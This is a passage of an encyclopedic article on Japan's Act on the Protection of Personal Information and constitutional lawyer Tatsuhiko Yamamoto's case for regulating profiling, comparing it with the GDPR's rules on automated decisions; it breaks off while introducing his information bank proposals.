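# Tatsuhiko Yamamoto on Japan's personal information law and the regulation of profiling

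## Japan's personal information law and what the 2015 amendment left out

The Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) is Japan's general data protection statute. Parliament passed it in 2003, and it came fully into force in April 2005. It sets duties for businesses that keep personal information in databases, and the Personal Information Protection Commission (PPC) enforces it. According to PwC's *Amendments to Japan’s Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2026), the Act also covers companies outside Japan when they handle information about people in Japan in connection with offering them goods or services.

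The Act's strictest rules apply when a business obtains data and when it gives the data to someone else. In between, a business can use software to analyze its records and infer facts that nobody gave it, for example that a customer is pregnant or unlikely to repay a loan. This is called profiling. The 2015 amendment, the Act's first major revision, contained no rule on it. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a constitutional lawyer at Keio University in Tokyo, regards that omission as the law's central weakness.

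### Tatsuhiko Yamamoto

Yamamoto (born 1976) studied at Keio, holds a doctorate in law and is a professor at the university's law school. A profile from the Science Council of Japan also lists him as co-director of Keio's X Dignity Center and chair of the Digital Agency's study group on international data governance. His books include *Thoughts on Privacy Rights*, *Scary Big Data* (2017) and *AI and the Constitution* (2018), which he edited. The last of these explains why a constitutional lawyer writes about a statute for private companies. Yokota's (2019) review of it, *効率性や経済合理性を「ほどほどに」統御するための公法学*, highlights the claim in Yamamoto's introduction that the constitution not only restrains the state but also obliges it to act so that constitutional principles hold in the market. The Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Tatsuhiko Yamamoto* lists him as a member of government committees on AI governance,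 on digital platforms and on the accreditation of information banks, which are certified businesses that manage a person's data and pass them to others on that person's behalf. The PPC's secretariat interviewed him and 10 other experts for *個人情報保護政策に係る検討の視点* (2025), a paper on the basic design of the law. He is also one of eight experts in the PPC's *「「個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しに係る検討」の今後の検討の進め方」に対して寄せられた意見の概要* (2025), a digest of opinions received by April of that year. Reports from such bodies are collective documents, so they are poor evidence of Yamamoto's own views.

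### What the Act requires of a business

Suppose a drugstore chain wants to start a loyalty card. Under Article 17, it must first specify, as precisely as it can, what it will use members' information for. Under Article 18, it can use the information only for that purpose unless the member agrees to another, and under Article 21, it must publish the purpose or tell members what it is.

The chain ordinarily needs no consent to collect the data. It may record names, addresses and every purchase, provided that it does not obtain them by deceit or other improper means, which Article 20(1) forbids. Article 20(2) requires a business to get a person's consent before acquiring sensitive personal information (*yō-hairyo kojin jōhō*), with exceptions for such things as legal obligations and emergencies. Article 2(3) defines this category, which covers race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal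 record and similar facts. English texts such as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/419* (2019) call it "special care-required personal information". The chain could not obtain a member's medical history from a clinic, for example, without the member's consent.

Yamamoto's older papers cite this consent rule as Article 17(2), its number until April 2022. Article 17 is now the rule on stating a purpose, so the older citations are easy to misread. The 2026 amendment should cause less confusion over numbering, because many of its new articles have branch numbers, such as 21-2 and 30-2, that place them between existing articles (Watanabe 2026, *令和8年改正個人情報保護法*, a law firm's guide to the new text).

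Passing data on is the next point of control. Article 27(1) forbids a business to give personal data to a third party without the person's prior consent. The exceptions, which the Council for Promotion of Regulatory Reform's *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて* (2026) reproduces, cover these cases:

- disclosures under other laws
- the protection of life, body or property where consent is hard to get
- public health and the sound upbringing of children, again where consent is hard to get
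- cooperation with public authorities
- academic research, under certain conditions

A business can also transfer ordinary data on an opt-out basis, stopping only if the person objects.

Members have the right to ask the chain to show them the data it holds on them (Article 33), correct factual errors (Article 34) and, on certain grounds, stop using or delete the data (Article 35). The chain must also keep the data secure and supervise the employees and contractors who handle it.

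According to the PPC, notices, published purposes and requests for consent are supposed to let people watch over the businesses that hold their data, so that the two parties largely regulate its handling between themselves. The experts and organisations that the secretariat interviewed doubted that this works. They shared the view that individuals know too little, and have too little bargaining power, to improve a company's handling of data by monitoring it themselves.

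Such a scheme does not handle profiling well. The purpose rule limits profiling somewhat, because a business would need fresh consent to analyse data for a purpose it had not announced. But the business writes the purpose itself. If the drugstore chain has announced that it analyses purchases for marketing, the duties set out above do not determine which facts about its members it may try to infer.

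### Profiling and its three stages

Yamamoto takes his definition of profiling from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 4(4) defines profiling as any automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate personal aspects of an individual, in particular to analyse or predict their work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements. Yamamoto presented *プロファイリングの法的諸論点（試論）* (2017), a paper on the legal issues of profiling, to a study group in December of that year. It opens with the GDPR definition and, following EU guidelines published two months earlier, breaks it into three elements. The processing must be automated, concern personal data, and aim to evaluate something personal about a human being. Prediction is the typical aim but is not required, and under the guidelines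 even sorting people by characteristics such as age or sex can count as profiling.

Yamamoto's first example, and the standard one, is the US retailer Target. Its analysts noticed that pregnant women changed what they bought, for instance by switching to unscented lotion and mineral supplements. The company's software used such purchases to estimate how likely a customer was to be pregnant. Target then sent coupons for baby goods to likely mothers-to-be, who had told the company nothing about a pregnancy.

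Similar systems were arriving in Japan while the 2015 amendment was taking effect. Yamamoto cites newspaper reports from 2017 on a plan by Mizuho Bank and SoftBank to score loan applicants. The score would draw on their bank account activity and whether they had paid their phone bills, and applicants could receive the money in as little as thirty minutes.

In each of these cases, the company collects data (purchases, account movements), draws an inference from them (pregnancy, creditworthiness) and uses the result to send a coupon or refuse a loan. A legislator can intervene at any of these steps. Yamamoto ends his paper with a list of open questions, including how to balance rules on acquiring data, on the profiling itself and on using its results. He also asks whether the APPI is the right place for such rules, or whether laws for particular industries should govern the use of profiles.

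In January 2025, the PPC's secretariat made much the same division. It distinguished between obtaining information without the person's knowledge, evaluating and sorting people through data analysis, and acting on the person based on that evaluation. It suggested that rules would fit better if legislators considered each stage separately. The paper does not attribute the idea to any individual interviewee.

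The distinction matters because data that are harmless at collection may yield an intimate inference. A law that sorts data by how sensitive they are when collected will treat a receipt for lotion as ordinary, even if it later helps reveal something about the buyer's health. The harm may also come late. A credit score, for example, does little damage until a bank relies on it to turn someone down.

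### The 2015 amendment

In September 2013 the government convened a study group on personal data, with members from universities, law firms, consumer organisations and business. Katsuya Uga, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chaired it from January 2014. The Yamamoto listed as a member is Ryūichi Yamamoto, who spoke to the group about medical data, not the constitutional lawyer Tatsuhiko Yamamoto. The group settled its draft at its twelfth meeting, on 19 June 2014, and five days later the government's IT strategy headquarters adopted an outline for reform. The full outline accompanies the Cabinet Secretariat's slides on the progress of the reform, *パーソナルデータの利活用に関する制度改正の状況* (2014).

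The drafters worried above all that companies were making too little use of personal data. They wrote that businesses that had violated nobody's rights were holding back because the boundaries of "personal information" were unclear and a misstep could bring public criticism. In the outline, they called this a "wall" and proposed several ways to remove it. Companies would be allowed to share data without consent after processing the data to make individuals harder to identify. An independent regulator would take over supervision from the ministers responsible for each industry. The definition of personal information would become clearer, and a new category of sensitive information would receive more careful treatment.

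Profiling appears on the last two pages, under the heading of matters for continued study, together with dispute resolution, privacy impact assessments and brokers who trade in lists of names. A single sentence mentions the innovation people expected from combining data across fields, and leaves for later what should count as profiling and what measures would prevent harm to individuals. The further study was to take account of the actual damage so far, the effectiveness of voluntary industry measures, and developments abroad.

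Two other passages in the outline come close to the subject. One was a promise of measures for cases in which a business combines and analyses data until it can identify a particular person without that person's knowledge. Those measures concern identifying people, whereas Target already knew who its customers were and wanted to learn something about them. The other passage gave harm from data analysis as an example of what industry bodies might cover in their own rules, which the new regulator could then approve.

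The government knew about the issue, since the Cabinet Secretariat's slides list limits on profiling among the features of the draft EU regulation then under negotiation. Japan's drafters chose to wait, and one of their conditions for acting, evidence of actual damage, was hard to meet. As the EU guidelines that Yamamoto quotes point out, people often cannot see that profiling is taking place, and they are unlikely to complain about an inference they do not know about.

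The Diet passed the amendment in September 2015, and it came fully into force in May 2017. It created the PPC, which began work in 2016 as the successor to a smaller commission that oversaw the national identification number. It also created the category of sensitive personal information. The outline had floated a ban in principle on *handling* such information, with consent as an exception, but the enacted rule requires consent for *acquiring* it. The difference matters for profiling because a ban on handling would arguably have covered sensitive information however the business obtained it. Under the enacted rule, a company that works out a customer's illness from shopping records needs consent only if doing so counts as "acquiring" that information.

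Yamamoto had argued by 2016 that certain kinds of AI profiling should count as acquisition. His 2017 paper quotes two responses from 2016. Uga, who had chaired the study group, called the point an important question of interpretation in the fifth edition of his commentary on the Act. Shizuo Fujiwara, who generally denies that inference is acquisition, called Yamamoto's view a valuable contribution from constitutional law. He thought it hard to accept as a general rule, but would not exclude it where a person's creed was at stake. So within a year of the amendment, specialists had acknowledged that there might be a way around its main new safeguard.

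Yamamoto observed in 2017 that the outline had deferred the issue of profiling and that the amended Act did not mention it. People could not tell which of their characteristics a company was evaluating, by what method, or how the result affected its decisions. He added that most Japanese scholars were still focused on leaks and transfers to third parties. One exception was Takechi (2017), who judged in *ビッグデータ時代におけるプロファイリングと労働者への脅威*, a study of profiling in the workplace, that Japan had left the practice almost untouched compared with other countries, even as employers adopted it.

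In April 2017 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications issued guidelines on the personal information of television audiences. Under Article 34, businesses that handle viewing histories are to take care not to infer sensitive personal information from them, or to let others do so. In a draft commentary quoted in Yamamoto (2019), *AI 時代のプライバシーとデータ保護*, the ministry explained that a long record of what someone watches can reveal their tastes with high probability and, depending on the method of analysis, also their creed. Yamamoto calls the rule Japan's first regulation of profiling. It is a duty of care in a ministry guideline and applies only to viewing data.

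### The amendments since 2015

The APPI now changes more often, because the government must review it every three years, under a clause that the PPC's *「個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しに係る検討」の今後の検討の進め方について* (2025) sets out. Three further amendments have followed:

- 2020 (Act No. 44, fully in force on 1 April 2022): prohibited improper uses of personal information, among other changes.
- 2021 (Act No. 37, in force in stages from April 2022 to April 2023): brought businesses and public bodies under a single Act.
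- 2026 (Act No. 56, passed on 10 July and promulgated on 17 July): introduced administrative fines, which the 2014 outline had also put off; by Watanabe's timetable some provisions start on 17 January 2027 and the rest by July 2028.

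## Why Yamamoto wants rules on profiling itself

Yamamoto compares Japan's data protection law to a castle. At the end of his December 2017 paper, he argues that legislators worked hard on the outer moat and left the keep empty. The moat is the rules on leaks and on transfers to third parties. The keep, which the moat is there to protect, is people's interest in stopping others from piecing together their data and learning private things about them without their knowledge.

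Yamamoto bases his argument on history. He suggests that when Japanese lawyers began to write about privacy in terms of information, their greatest fear was that someone would gather a person's scattered records, link them and expose a side of that person's life. He credits this point to Hiromitsu Takagi, a researcher at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology and now a critic of his theory. Limits on transfers made such linking harder, but people feared the analysis itself. Yamamoto therefore finds a statute with strict rules on transfers and none on profiling "mysterious", because it is no longer clear why transfers were restricted.

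Yamamoto does not blame the law's earlier drafters for not regulating profiling. Profiling used to depend on human intuition and predicted poorly, so there was less need to regulate it, and nobody had a clear idea of how to do so. He thinks neither reason still holds.

### How software differs from a hunch

Yamamoto lists five differences between profiling by software and the way shopkeepers have always sized up their customers: the volume of data, automation, apparent objectivity, unpredictability, and the breadth and detail of what a company can evaluate.

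A bank manager judges an applicant from a few facts and long experience. People know that such a judgment leaves things out, so the applicant can ask the manager to look again. An algorithm's score is harder to correct because it is computed from thousands of records, without hunches, and so looks scientific and complete.

Algorithms also use correlations that nobody would guess. Yamamoto mentions beer and nappies, curly fries and intelligence, and cheese consumption and deaths by entanglement in bedsheets. The last is a well-known coincidence and would make a poor predictor. If people cannot tell which of their habits a company is using to assess them, they may grow cautious about all their habits.

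Volume, automation and breadth look like differences of degree, which would not refute the sceptic on their own. Yamamoto's points about objectivity and unpredictability are stronger, because these features affect whether a person can foresee a judgement and argue with it. He also refers to the GPS tracking case, in which the Supreme Court declined to equate a hidden tracker on a car with an officer watching the road.

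### Inference as a way around consent

Article 13 of Japan's Constitution requires respect for people as individuals, and constitutional lawyers derive the right to privacy from it. Yamamoto argues on privacy grounds that inference lets a company bypass the APPI's consent rule. For example, a drugstore chain can infer from a member's purchases that the member is probably depressed, but it would need the member's consent to get that information from a clinic.

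Anonymity offers limited protection. In his 2019 paper, Yamamoto cites work by Yoshiura and colleagues at the University of Electro-Communications, who inferred the attributes of people posting anonymously on Twitter. They could then work out who had written the posts by matching those attributes against CVs that an employer already holds.

The legal dispute is over the word "acquire" in Article 20(2). On the standard reading, a company acquires information by obtaining it from somewhere, so a company that infers a fact has produced information rather than acquired it.

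Yamamoto bases his case for treating some AI profiling as acquisition mainly on the Tokyo District Court's judgment of 28 September 1964 on *After the Banquet*, a novel by Yukio Mishima. A former foreign minister had recognised himself in it and sued. The court held that even fiction can infringe privacy if an ordinary reader could reasonably mistake it for the person's real private life. Information can therefore invade privacy even if it is false or did not come from the person. Yamamoto applies this to profiles, which are also plausible accounts of someone's private life that may be wrong.

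The analogy has limits. The court was protecting people against the publication of their private lives, and a profile may never leave a company's servers. An inference can also invade privacy without being an "acquisition" under a statute that parliament passed 39 years later. Yamamoto links the right to privacy to the statute in *日本における情報プライバシー権と個人データ保護* (2025), his slides for the Internet Week conference that November. Article 3 of the APPI calls for careful handling of personal information out of respect for the individual's personality, and the government's basic policy of 2022 connects that article to Article 13 of the Constitution. He concludes that the constitutional right to privacy can influence how courts and officials read the Act.

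Other specialists agree with him only in part. Katsuya Uga repeated his remark that this was an important question of interpretation in the 2018 edition of his commentary, so he still regarded it as open. Shizuo Fujiwara concedes the point only for creed. A rule limited to creed would cover a company that infers a customer's politics, but not one that infers an illness.

The closest thing to official support is the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' draft commentary on Article 34 of its 2017 broadcasting guidelines, which Yamamoto quotes at length. The ministry restates the general view that information which merely allows someone to infer a sensitive fact is not itself sensitive. Under that view viewing records are not sensitive, but it remains open whether the conclusions a broadcaster draws from them are. The ministry then warns that inferring sensitive facts from huge amounts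 of data, beyond what viewers agreed to, may infringe privacy, borrowing the 1964 court's language about information that people would take as true. It adds that it cannot rule out that such inference leads to acquiring sensitive personal information.

This is encouraging for Yamamoto, but the ministry's reasons are specific to broadcasting. It wanted people to watch television without hesitation, and it tied that aim to free expression and democracy under the Broadcasting Act. A bank or a drugstore could reasonably argue that those reasons do not apply to it.

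By 2019 Yamamoto was more cautious. He wrote that there was room to read the law as requiring prior consent for highly accurate predictions of sensitive facts, and that if lawyers rejected this reading, a right to opt out would matter more. His emphasis on accuracy does not fit well with the 1964 judgment, which required only that the story seem true. Confidently but wrongly inferring that someone is depressed could harm that person as much as inferring it correctly.

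### The virtual slum

Yamamoto's other constitutional arguments concern what happens when organisations act on profiles. Under Article 14, which guarantees equality, he first discusses discrimination against groups that have long suffered it. One cause is missing data. When Boston used GPS signals from residents' smartphones to survey its roads, it found that repairs would go mostly to wealthy districts, because many poorer residents had no smartphone. Another cause is biased data. St George's Hospital in Britain used past admissions decisions to build an algorithm for finding good medical students. Those decisions had disadvantaged women and ethnic minorities, and the algorithm reproduced the bias.

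Profiling could also create new groups of excluded people. Yamamoto illustrates this with a story in *Scary Big Data* that he based on a 2014 article by the American law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale.

A student, X, applies for a job at a telecommunications company that uses AI to predict applicants' suitability. The company keeps the criteria secret. After being rejected, X learns that the system also looks at social media, and wonders whether the cause was an online friendship with a civic activist, or a "like" given years ago to a photograph of a foreign dissident. X takes a job in a fast-food restaurant and tries again the next year, without success. Two other companies that use the same system also reject X. When X asks the first company to explain, it refuses because its methods are a trade secret.

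X drifts between low-paid jobs at employers that do not use such software, and studies business in the evenings. At 30, X applies online for a loan to start a company. The bank uses its own AI system to predict whether applicants will repay, and refuses the loan, again without giving a reason. X cannot tell whether the years of low-paid work were to blame. Many others are in the same position, but X avoids them because X has heard that contact with them lowers a person's score. Finally, an organisation that monitors users' health sends X a message saying that X appears to be depressed and should take care.

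Yamamoto says people like X form a "virtual slum". Because several employers use the same system, a single low rating counts against X with all of them. Its consequences may then count against X elsewhere, as the low-paid work perhaps did at the bank. Nobody gives reasons, so X cannot know what to change. The story is invented, so it shows how such exclusion could happen but not how common it is. The story also depends on particular conditions, above all secret criteria and a shared system, which a legislator could address separately.

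Suppose that 30 in every 100 people with X's characteristics fail to repay their loans. Even if that figure is accurate for the group, 70 of those people would have repaid, and the bank cannot tell from it whether X is one of them. If the bank turns away all 100, it judges them as members of a category rather than as individuals. Yamamoto gives two reasons why organisations nevertheless treat such scores as final. One is automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. The other is cost, since relying on a score with known errors may still be cheaper than examining each person.

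His example of the first problem comes from Wisconsin, where courts used COMPAS, a program that rates offenders' risk of reoffending on a ten-point scale from more than 130 pieces of information. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to consider the rating when sentencing, as long as they did not treat it as conclusive and were warned about its weaknesses. According to a *Harvard Law Review* critique that Yamamoto cites, judges will end up relying on the rating anyway, because they cannot assess it and face pressure to use it.

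He sees all this as a return to a "pre-modern" world, in which a person's status group determined what kind of life they could lead. That system was efficient, but respect for the individual, as he understands Article 13, means spending time and money to consider each person's circumstances.

It also means allowing people to leave their past behind. More data generally make predictions more accurate, so companies have a reason to keep using old facts. Yamamoto contrasts this with two Supreme Court rulings. In 1994 the court protected a man whose conviction was revealed in a non-fiction book more than twelve years after his trial, recognising an interest in rebuilding his life undisturbed. In 2013 it struck down a rule on inheritance because the law should not disadvantage children for something they could neither choose nor change. Yamamoto asks whether profiling should be barred from using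 some facts for similar reasons.

X's employers and bank are private companies, so Yamamoto has to rely on the state's duty to protect basic rights in the market. Articles 13 and 14 therefore mainly support the case for legislation, and do not by themselves give X a claim against the bank. Yamamoto returns to the state's duty in *自己情報コントロール権をめぐって* (2020), a published dialogue with Masahiro Sogabe, a constitutional lawyer at Kyoto University.

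### Elections and advertising

Yamamoto extends the argument to elections. In a Facebook experiment, users who saw the location of their polling place, photographs of friends who had voted and a button to announce their own vote were more likely to vote. A platform that could predict users' political views might show these prompts only to one party's supporters. The American legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls this "digital gerrymandering".

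Yamamoto's 2019 paper illustrates a related worry about advertising with a hypothetical case. A health-food company infers that a man is anxious about his weight and pays a portal site to show him several days of news about the dangers. Once his browsing confirms that he is more worried, the company advertises diet products to him. Yamamoto leaves open whether this is a matter for privacy, consumer protection or data protection law.

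### Benefits and costs

Yamamoto grants that profiling has merits. He suggests, for example, that with profiling a person's prospects need not depend on a single attempt, which could help a capable applicant who interviews badly.

Rules on profiling can also make decisions less accurate. If a bank may not use a fact that predicts default, it will probably make more mistakes, refusing some people who would have repaid and lending to others who will not. Yamamoto lists the balance between accuracy and fairness among his open questions and offers no formula for it. In 2019 he complained that the existing law hid such trade-offs.

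Yamamoto's concerns can also conflict with each other. The obvious remedy for Boston's problem was to collect more data about poorer residents, but the privacy argument is for collecting less. He notices a version of this conflict when he writes that people who guard their privacy may become an underrepresented minority.

### Takagi and the right to control one's information

Takagi agrees that profiling can be harmful, but in *データ利活用に対する個人情報保護法の支障と解消* (2025), slides for a government study group, he writes that the problem lies in decisions about people. He calls the view that it lies in inferring or generating information "Yamamoto's theory". For Takagi, data protection law exists chiefly to ensure that when organisations use data to evaluate people and treat them differently, they do so properly.

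Takagi wants relevance to be the safeguard. Suppose a lender infers customers' musical tastes from their listening history and uses them to set credit limits. Takagi objects even if musical taste correlates with repayment, because the two have no rational connection. He traces the principle to American reports of the 1970s and the OECD's 1980 guidelines, and argues that Japanese scholars overlooked it. One of those reports, from 1973, warned against "statistical stereotyping", the assumption that each member of a group will behave as statistics predict for the group. That warning is very close to Yamamoto's complaint about X.

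A relevance rule would help X without straining the meaning of "acquire", since an old "like" on a photograph has little to do with working for a telecommunications company. It would do less about the Target case, because purchases of unscented lotion are arguably relevant to who might want baby goods, and people are troubled that the company found out at all. Takagi treats the protection of private life and the freedom to refuse marketing as secondary interests that the law protects only incidentally. Yamamoto's focus on inference addresses the concern about Target more directly than Takagi's theory does.

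They disagree more deeply about informational self-determination, the claim that people have a right to control information about themselves. The constitutional scholar Kōji Satō developed the Japanese version, which was long the prevailing view. Murakami (2023), in *情報プライバシー権の類型化に向けた一考察*, finds that it has drawn more critics as new technology has made real consent harder to obtain. Hyōgo Prefecture's *自己情報コントロール権について* records that the drafters of the national legislation avoided the phrase, partly because scholars could not agree on its meaning. Takagi wants scholars to abandon the idea. He suspects that it led to Japan's general requirement of consent for transfers to third parties, which he considers excessive.

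Yamamoto had answered an earlier version of this criticism in the 2020 dialogue, where he mentioned Takagi by name. He agreed that preventing unfair sorting was a very important aim of the law, but said it was one of several, along with personal autonomy and democracy. He argued that self-determination serves all of these aims, much as freedom of expression serves both self-fulfilment and self-government. Legislators can therefore use self-determination as a working guide without deciding each time which deeper value is at stake.

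Sogabe accepted this structure but did not see why self-determination should be central to it. The law could protect job applicants by limiting which data employers may use, without relying on anyone's control over the data. He preferred a right to the proper handling of one's information, an idea that Otonashi develops at length in *プライバシー権の再構成*. Yamamoto replied with the case of a person who distrusts a company even though it handles their data impeccably. A right to control would let the person withdraw the data, but a right to proper handling may not.

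Yamamoto conceded in the same discussion that nobody can realistically consent to every use of their data. He added that profiling changes what can be learned from data over time, so consent given once means little. This weakens the practical value of his reading of Article 20(2), because a company that had to treat inference as acquisition would presumably just add another consent request. He would prefer people to make fewer, larger choices, such as which information bank to trust with their data.

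Yamamoto still held to self-determination in the 2025 slides, which answer the critics of consent without naming Takagi. He compares companies that design confusing consent screens and then dismiss consent as unworkable to someone who deliberately builds a pool nobody can swim in, then tells people to give up swimming because they are bad at it. He also points out that few voters study party manifestos, yet nobody proposes to take away their votes. He now describes the right as a person's real choice about whom to share information with, together with interfaces and systems that make the choice possible and hold companies to it. This answers part of Yamada's (2026) objection, in *個人情報保護の私法的基礎に関する序論的考察（4・完）*, that legal models built on exclusive control do not suit personal data. Yamamoto had already said in 2020 that information cannot be owned exclusively and that the point is to decide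 who shares it.

Yamamoto and Takagi agree more about data not used to single people out. Yamamoto sees no basic conflict with individual rights when companies use data in aggregate, for instance to develop AI. Takagi likewise argues, in *CNIL’s Misunderstanding of “Statistical Purposes” under the GDPR* (2026), that the threat comes from applying a model to individuals, not from building it.

In 2024, the PPC's secretariat consulted experts and organisations on four risks to individuals: that others evaluate and sort them, approach them directly, or discover what they keep hidden, and that they cannot control their data as they wish. Takagi regards evaluation and sorting as the core concern and places loss of control outside the law's purpose. According to the secretariat's summary of the hearings (2024), most of those who commented said that all four were relevant and called for a balanced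 response. This is closer to Yamamoto's view that the law has several aims, but it does not show that self-determination is the best way to unite them.

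## What he takes from the European rules

In Yamamoto's story, X cannot stop the profiling, cannot learn the reasons for the low ratings and has nobody to appeal to. The GDPR, Yamamoto's main model, addresses each of these problems. He goes through the relevant articles in his December 2017 paper and again in *「完全自動意思決定」のガバナンス*, a longer article on governing fully automated decisions. Both rely heavily on guidelines from the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities.

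### The right to object

Under Article 21, a person can object to profiling that an organisation carries out for a public task or for its own legitimate interests. The organisation must then stop, unless it proves compelling legitimate grounds that outweigh the person's interests. According to the guidelines, a company's ordinary business interests would not be enough, but predicting the spread of an epidemic might be. This exception does not apply to direct marketing, so a European retailer that estimated pregnancies as Target did would have to stop profiling any customer who objected.

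Yamamoto describes this as an opt-out approach. Organisations must tell people clearly that they have the right to opt out. He adds that the GDPR's rights to correct and erase data cover the profile or score as well as the data used to produce it.

### Decisions by computer alone

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). Denying someone a social security benefit has legal effects. Rejecting an online credit application, or a job application that no human has looked at, is similarly significant.

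Targeted advertising usually falls outside Article 22, but the guidelines allow exceptions, such as gambling advertisements that a company repeatedly shows to someone in financial difficulty. Yamamoto infers that the article may cover manipulative advertising aimed at vulnerable people. This could include his example of the man anxious about his weight.

An organisation may still leave such a decision to a computer in three situations:

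- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person, an exception that the guidelines read narrowly.
- EU or national law authorises it, for instance to prevent fraud or tax evasion, and provides its own safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

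Article 22(4) adds a stricter rule for sensitive data such as ethnic origin or political opinions. A computer may use such data for these decisions only with explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards in either case. Yamamoto asks, but does not answer, whether the rule also covers data that merely stand in for a sensitive fact. In an example he takes from the American scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, a model learns that a taste for hip-hop correlates with both job performance and race. Ignoring such proxies would let an employer discriminate without ever recording anyone's race, but covering all of them would make companies liable for correlations that they may discover only after using the system for some time.

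### One loan application, three cases

The guidelines use a loan example to show when Article 22 applies. If a bank's software gives every customer a credit score and the bank only keeps the score on file, the bank is profiling its customers but has not made a decision about them. Article 22 therefore does not apply, though a customer may be able to object under Article 21.

The customer then applies for a loan. A loan officer reads the score, considers the rest of the application and makes the decision. This decision uses profiling, but it also falls outside Article 22 because a human made it.

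In the third case, the software rejects the application and sends the customer the answer. Article 22 applies, so the bank must show that one of the exceptions covers the decision. If it relies on the contract or on consent, the customer can ask for a person to review the application.

The second case can easily turn into the third. If the officer routinely follows the score, the decision counts as solely automated under the guidelines. Companies cannot escape the rule by "fabricating" human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data. Yamamoto calls this the principle of human involvement and stresses that the involvement must be real. He compares it with *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin case on COMPAS, in which the court required that judges be warned, among other things, that the program's weighting of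 factors was secret.

Yamamoto concedes that neither the GDPR nor the guidelines settle how much an officer must do. He finds this gap reasonable, since how a computer's estimate should relate to human judgement is still open to debate. A harder problem is that a rejected applicant has almost no way of knowing whether the officer thought about the case or just clicked a button.

### Explaining the logic

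Articles 13 to 15 deal with secrecy. Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation that makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22 must tell people so and give them meaningful information about the logic involved, the significance of the decisions and their likely consequences for them. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information.

Yamamoto emphasises that companies do not have to disclose the full algorithm. The guidelines tell them to find a simple way to explain the reasons or criteria for their decisions. A bank that rejects an applicant because of a credit score should be able to explain which main characteristics it considered, where the information came from and why it was relevant, even if a credit agency supplied the score.

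On consequences, the guidelines describe an insurer that bases premiums on how customers drive. It could offer an app that compares them with imaginary drivers with dangerous habits and gives tips on how to improve. Yamamoto sees this as respecting autonomy. Unlike X, who never learned what to change, a driver who knows that sharp braking raises the premium can brake more gently.

It is less clear how much a company must explain. Yamamoto, again drawing on Selbst and Barocas, distinguishes two purposes of an explanation. An explanation of the outcome helps the applicant do better next time, for example by describing the smallest change that would have led the bank to approve the application. An explanation of the system's logic lets people check whether the system is fair. The word "logic" in the GDPR suggests the second kind, but he does not think it settles the question.

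Machine learning makes either kind of explanation difficult because its strength is finding patterns that people would miss or cannot understand. A model with five variables is easier to explain than one with 500, but simplifying a model generally makes it less accurate. The GDPR does not specify how much accuracy a company should give up.

### Impact assessments and internal controls

Article 35 requires an organisation to assess the effects on data protection before it starts processing likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. Article 35(3) requires an assessment for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

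The assessment requirement omits the word "solely", which limits Article 22, and Yamamoto considers the omission deliberate. A bank whose loan officers make every final decision must therefore still assess its scoring system. He thinks this broader requirement compensates for the risk that courts or companies will read Article 22 narrowly.

Yamamoto's longer article offers a general theory that the GDPR works mainly by pushing companies to regulate themselves, because rights against automated decisions are vague and violations are hard to detect. Companies do this through impact assessments, audits, ethics committees, codes of conduct and certification. Their incentive is the threat of fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. When deciding on fines, regulators must consider factors such as technical safeguards and compliance with an approved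 code.

Yamamoto finds the same approach in American employment law. In two 1998 cases, the US Supreme Court held that an employer could escape liability for a supervisor's sexual harassment if it showed that it had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures available.

The weakness of this approach is that outsiders who cannot detect a violation will also struggle to tell a serious assessment from a formality. Yamamoto partly recognises this in a footnote, where he suggests making more use of whistleblower protection.

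### Applying the model in Japan

Yamamoto draws two main demands from the European rules. Companies should be open about profiling that infers sensitive personal information and get prior consent for it. Japan should also give people a way to take part in important decisions about them, such as those on lending and hiring, along the lines of Article 22 of the GDPR.

In his 2019 paper, Yamamoto tries to derive some of this protection from the APPI as it then stood. He argues that a company that infers sensitive facts should have to name that profiling when it states its purposes. For instance, a company that used purchase histories to estimate whether users were depressed, in order to market to them, would have to announce this. If it did not, users could demand that it stop, which Yamamoto thinks would in effect give Japan the opt-out in Article 21. The opt-out would be weaker, because a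 company that had announced the profiling could continue over a user's objection.

He also suggests that the ban on obtaining data by improper means might cover the systematic harvesting of public social media posts for profiling. He would treat credit scores and similar results as sensitive personal information if disclosing them could lead to discrimination. Companies would then need consent to pass them on, which would stop a low score from following someone like X from one organisation to another. But creditworthiness is not among the facts listed in Article 2(3), so this reading stretches the text. The same paper cites the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, whose definition of personal information expressly includes inferences about a consumer's preferences, behaviour or intelligence.

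In discussing the treatment of scores, Yamamoto refers to draft proposals on profiling that the Personal Data + Alpha study group published in the law journal *NBL* in January 2019. The group, which later published a final version in issue 1211, defined profiling as using personal data and algorithms to analyse or predict a particular individual's tastes, abilities, creditworthiness, intelligence, behaviour and so on. Unlike the GDPR, which defines profiling as a way of processing data, the group defined it as the evaluation itself. Yamamoto cites the group in 2019 and 2021 without saying whether he belonged to it, so its proposals are not good evidence of his own views.

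### The information bank proposals

Yamamoto had a chance to propose detailed rules in 2021, as a member of the government panel that sets the criteria for certifying information banks. According to a planning paper from that June, the panel took up profiling after discussing health data that fall outside the sensitive category. He presented his slides on profiling and information banks at the panel's nineteenth meeting, on 2 August. The date comes from the companion slides by Ikegai (2021), *EUのプロファイリング規制に関わるGDPR＋αルールの方向性*, which cover other EU rules.

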